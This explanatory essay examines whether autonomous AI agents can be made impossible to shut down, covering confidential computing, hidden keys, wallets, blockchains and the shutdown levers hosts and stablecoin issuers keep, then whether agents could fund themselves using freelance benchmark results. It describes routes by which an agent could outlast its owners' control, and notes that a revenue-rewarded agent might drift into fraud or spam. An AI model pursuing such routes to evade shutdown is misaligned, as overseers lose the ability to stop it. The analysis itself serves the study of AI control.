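Secure hardware, cryptocurrency wallets and blockchains each protect only part of an agent. People who call an agent unstoppable usually point to one of these.

Secure hardware can hide an agent's data from the company that hosts it. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor protects the memory so that the cloud operator's software can't read or alter it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one such machine and extends the protection to the graphics processor that runs the model. Omega is designed to keep the agents' data confidential and unaltered even if an attacker controls the host's operating system.

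The host can still switch off the machine, because Omega isn't designed to keep the agents running. Bodea and colleagues assume that an attacker may delay the agents' work, and they exclude denial-of-service attacks from the threats Omega defends against. Secure hardware of this kind provides confidentiality (others can't read the data) and integrity (others can't change it undetected), but not availability (the system keeps working).

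A confidential machine does limit what the cloud operator knows about the agents inside it and how precisely it can stop them. If one agent is sending fraudulent orders, the operator can't read the memory to find out which one, and may have to stop all of them. The operator can still see network traffic and knows who pays the bill. Omega uses secure hardware to give more control to the people who set its rules. A program outside each agent's reach checks the agent's tool calls and messages against a policy before they go ahead, and records them in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. This gives the agent's owner another way to stop it.

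Hu and Fangting describe a different use, in which the hardware generates an agent's secret keys and hides them even from the person who deployed the agent. That person then can't take back the agent's money or sign in its place. An owner could deliberately give up this part of its power to stop the agent. The host can still stop the agent, since it doesn't need a key to cut off the electricity.

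A wallet doesn't keep an agent running either. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, list the belief that it does among common misconceptions. They distinguish acting on one's own perception and learning from resisting tampering and shutdown. Today's agents do the first to a large extent but may not do the second at all. A wallet adds neither ability, but it lets the agent pay without a person approving each payment, which an ordinary bank's software can also do. An administrator can still turn off the servers the agent runs on.

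Blockchains have the strongest claim to being impossible to shut down. A public blockchain keeps copies of its records on thousands of independently owned computers, and no single owner can erase them. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, according to Allen and colleagues, though some other chains have failed repeatedly. The components have so many owners that no single owner controls a whole cut set.

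Even so, the owners can act together. Hu and Fangting recall that in 2016 the users of Ethereum, a large blockchain, halted a program called The DAO by changing the rules of the entire network. The decision was so contested that it split the network. This is a very disruptive way to stop one program, and nobody could count on it to stop a rogue purchasing agent.

Besides a ledger, an agent needs processors to run its model and suppliers who accept its money. Hu and Fangting write that such agents run on infrastructure designed so that no one can shut it down, but they describe several ways of restricting them. Websites can stop listing an agent's services, and firms can refuse to supply it with outside data. The issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, can freeze its funds. Allen and colleagues cite a report by Chainalysis, a firm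 that tracks cryptocurrency, which found that issuers often freeze funds when they learn of criminal use.

Hu and Fangting compare these measures to quarantine. An agent that can't pay for its next transaction freezes, but anyone can revive it later by sending it money.

Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments can affect how common self-sovereign agents are, but not whether any exist. They are probably right. A determined person could find a host that doesn't vet its customers, and getting several small hosts in different countries to act would be harder than getting one large host to act. But this is a much weaker claim than that nobody can stop a particular agent. Each copy still has a host that can switch it off, and the difficulty is finding all the hosts and getting them to act before new copies appear.

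### Whether agents can pay their own way

An agent without a sponsor has to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues count the costs of the model, tools, machines, transactions and failed attempts. They cited a benchmark as evidence that covering these costs was still hard. The best agent completed 2.5% of the benchmark's freelance projects, though that figure is now out of date.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the benchmark, which consists of 240 projects from professional freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The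 Decoder had earlier reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on only 218 projects because the June directive had cut off access to the model.

The average project paid $632.60. Multiplying this by the success rate gives a rough income per attempt, which the table compares with the testers' spending limit for each agent.

| Agent | Success rate | Income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
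| Manus, when the benchmark launched | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

Fable 5 succeeded about six times as often as the first leader, but it also had five times the budget. The cheaper Opus 4.8 did better relative to the spending limit. Most projects cost less than these limits, because the testers chose limits that agents would seldom reach. So on model costs alone, the best agents of mid-2026 may have been close to breaking even, and newer models have probably improved on them.

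The income figures are more doubtful because they depend on the assumption that each successful project pays the average. Half of the projects paid $200 or less. If Fable 5 succeeded only on $200 projects, it would earn about $32 per attempt, well below its limit.

Freelancing is also harder than the benchmark. The testers gave the agents their projects and left out work that needs direct contact with clients. A real freelancer has to find clients, answer their questions and keep a good reputation, which would be difficult for an agent that fails five times out of six. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that a high score wouldn't show that an agent could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

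However, Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could survive by being profitable at only a few narrow tasks. The benchmark's early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. But anyone with access to the same model can sell the same work. Upwork (2026), a freelance marketplace, reports that the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Those figures are for human freelancers, but they suggest that simple AI work pays less as more people offer it.

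Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue could drift into fraud or spam if these pay better than lawful work, and a freelance benchmark can't measure that. They also cite a developer whose agent earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, but we can't tell whether it made a profit without knowing its costs.

An agent could also keep running for a long time without earning anything. Qu and colleagues mention one system that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, a gift of $10,000 would keep an agent working around the clock for nearly 14 months. Anthropic estimates that a minimal container costs about $36 a month, so an agent that was idle most of the time could last for years. Such an agent would eventually run out of money and stop, but far too late to prevent most of the harm it might do.
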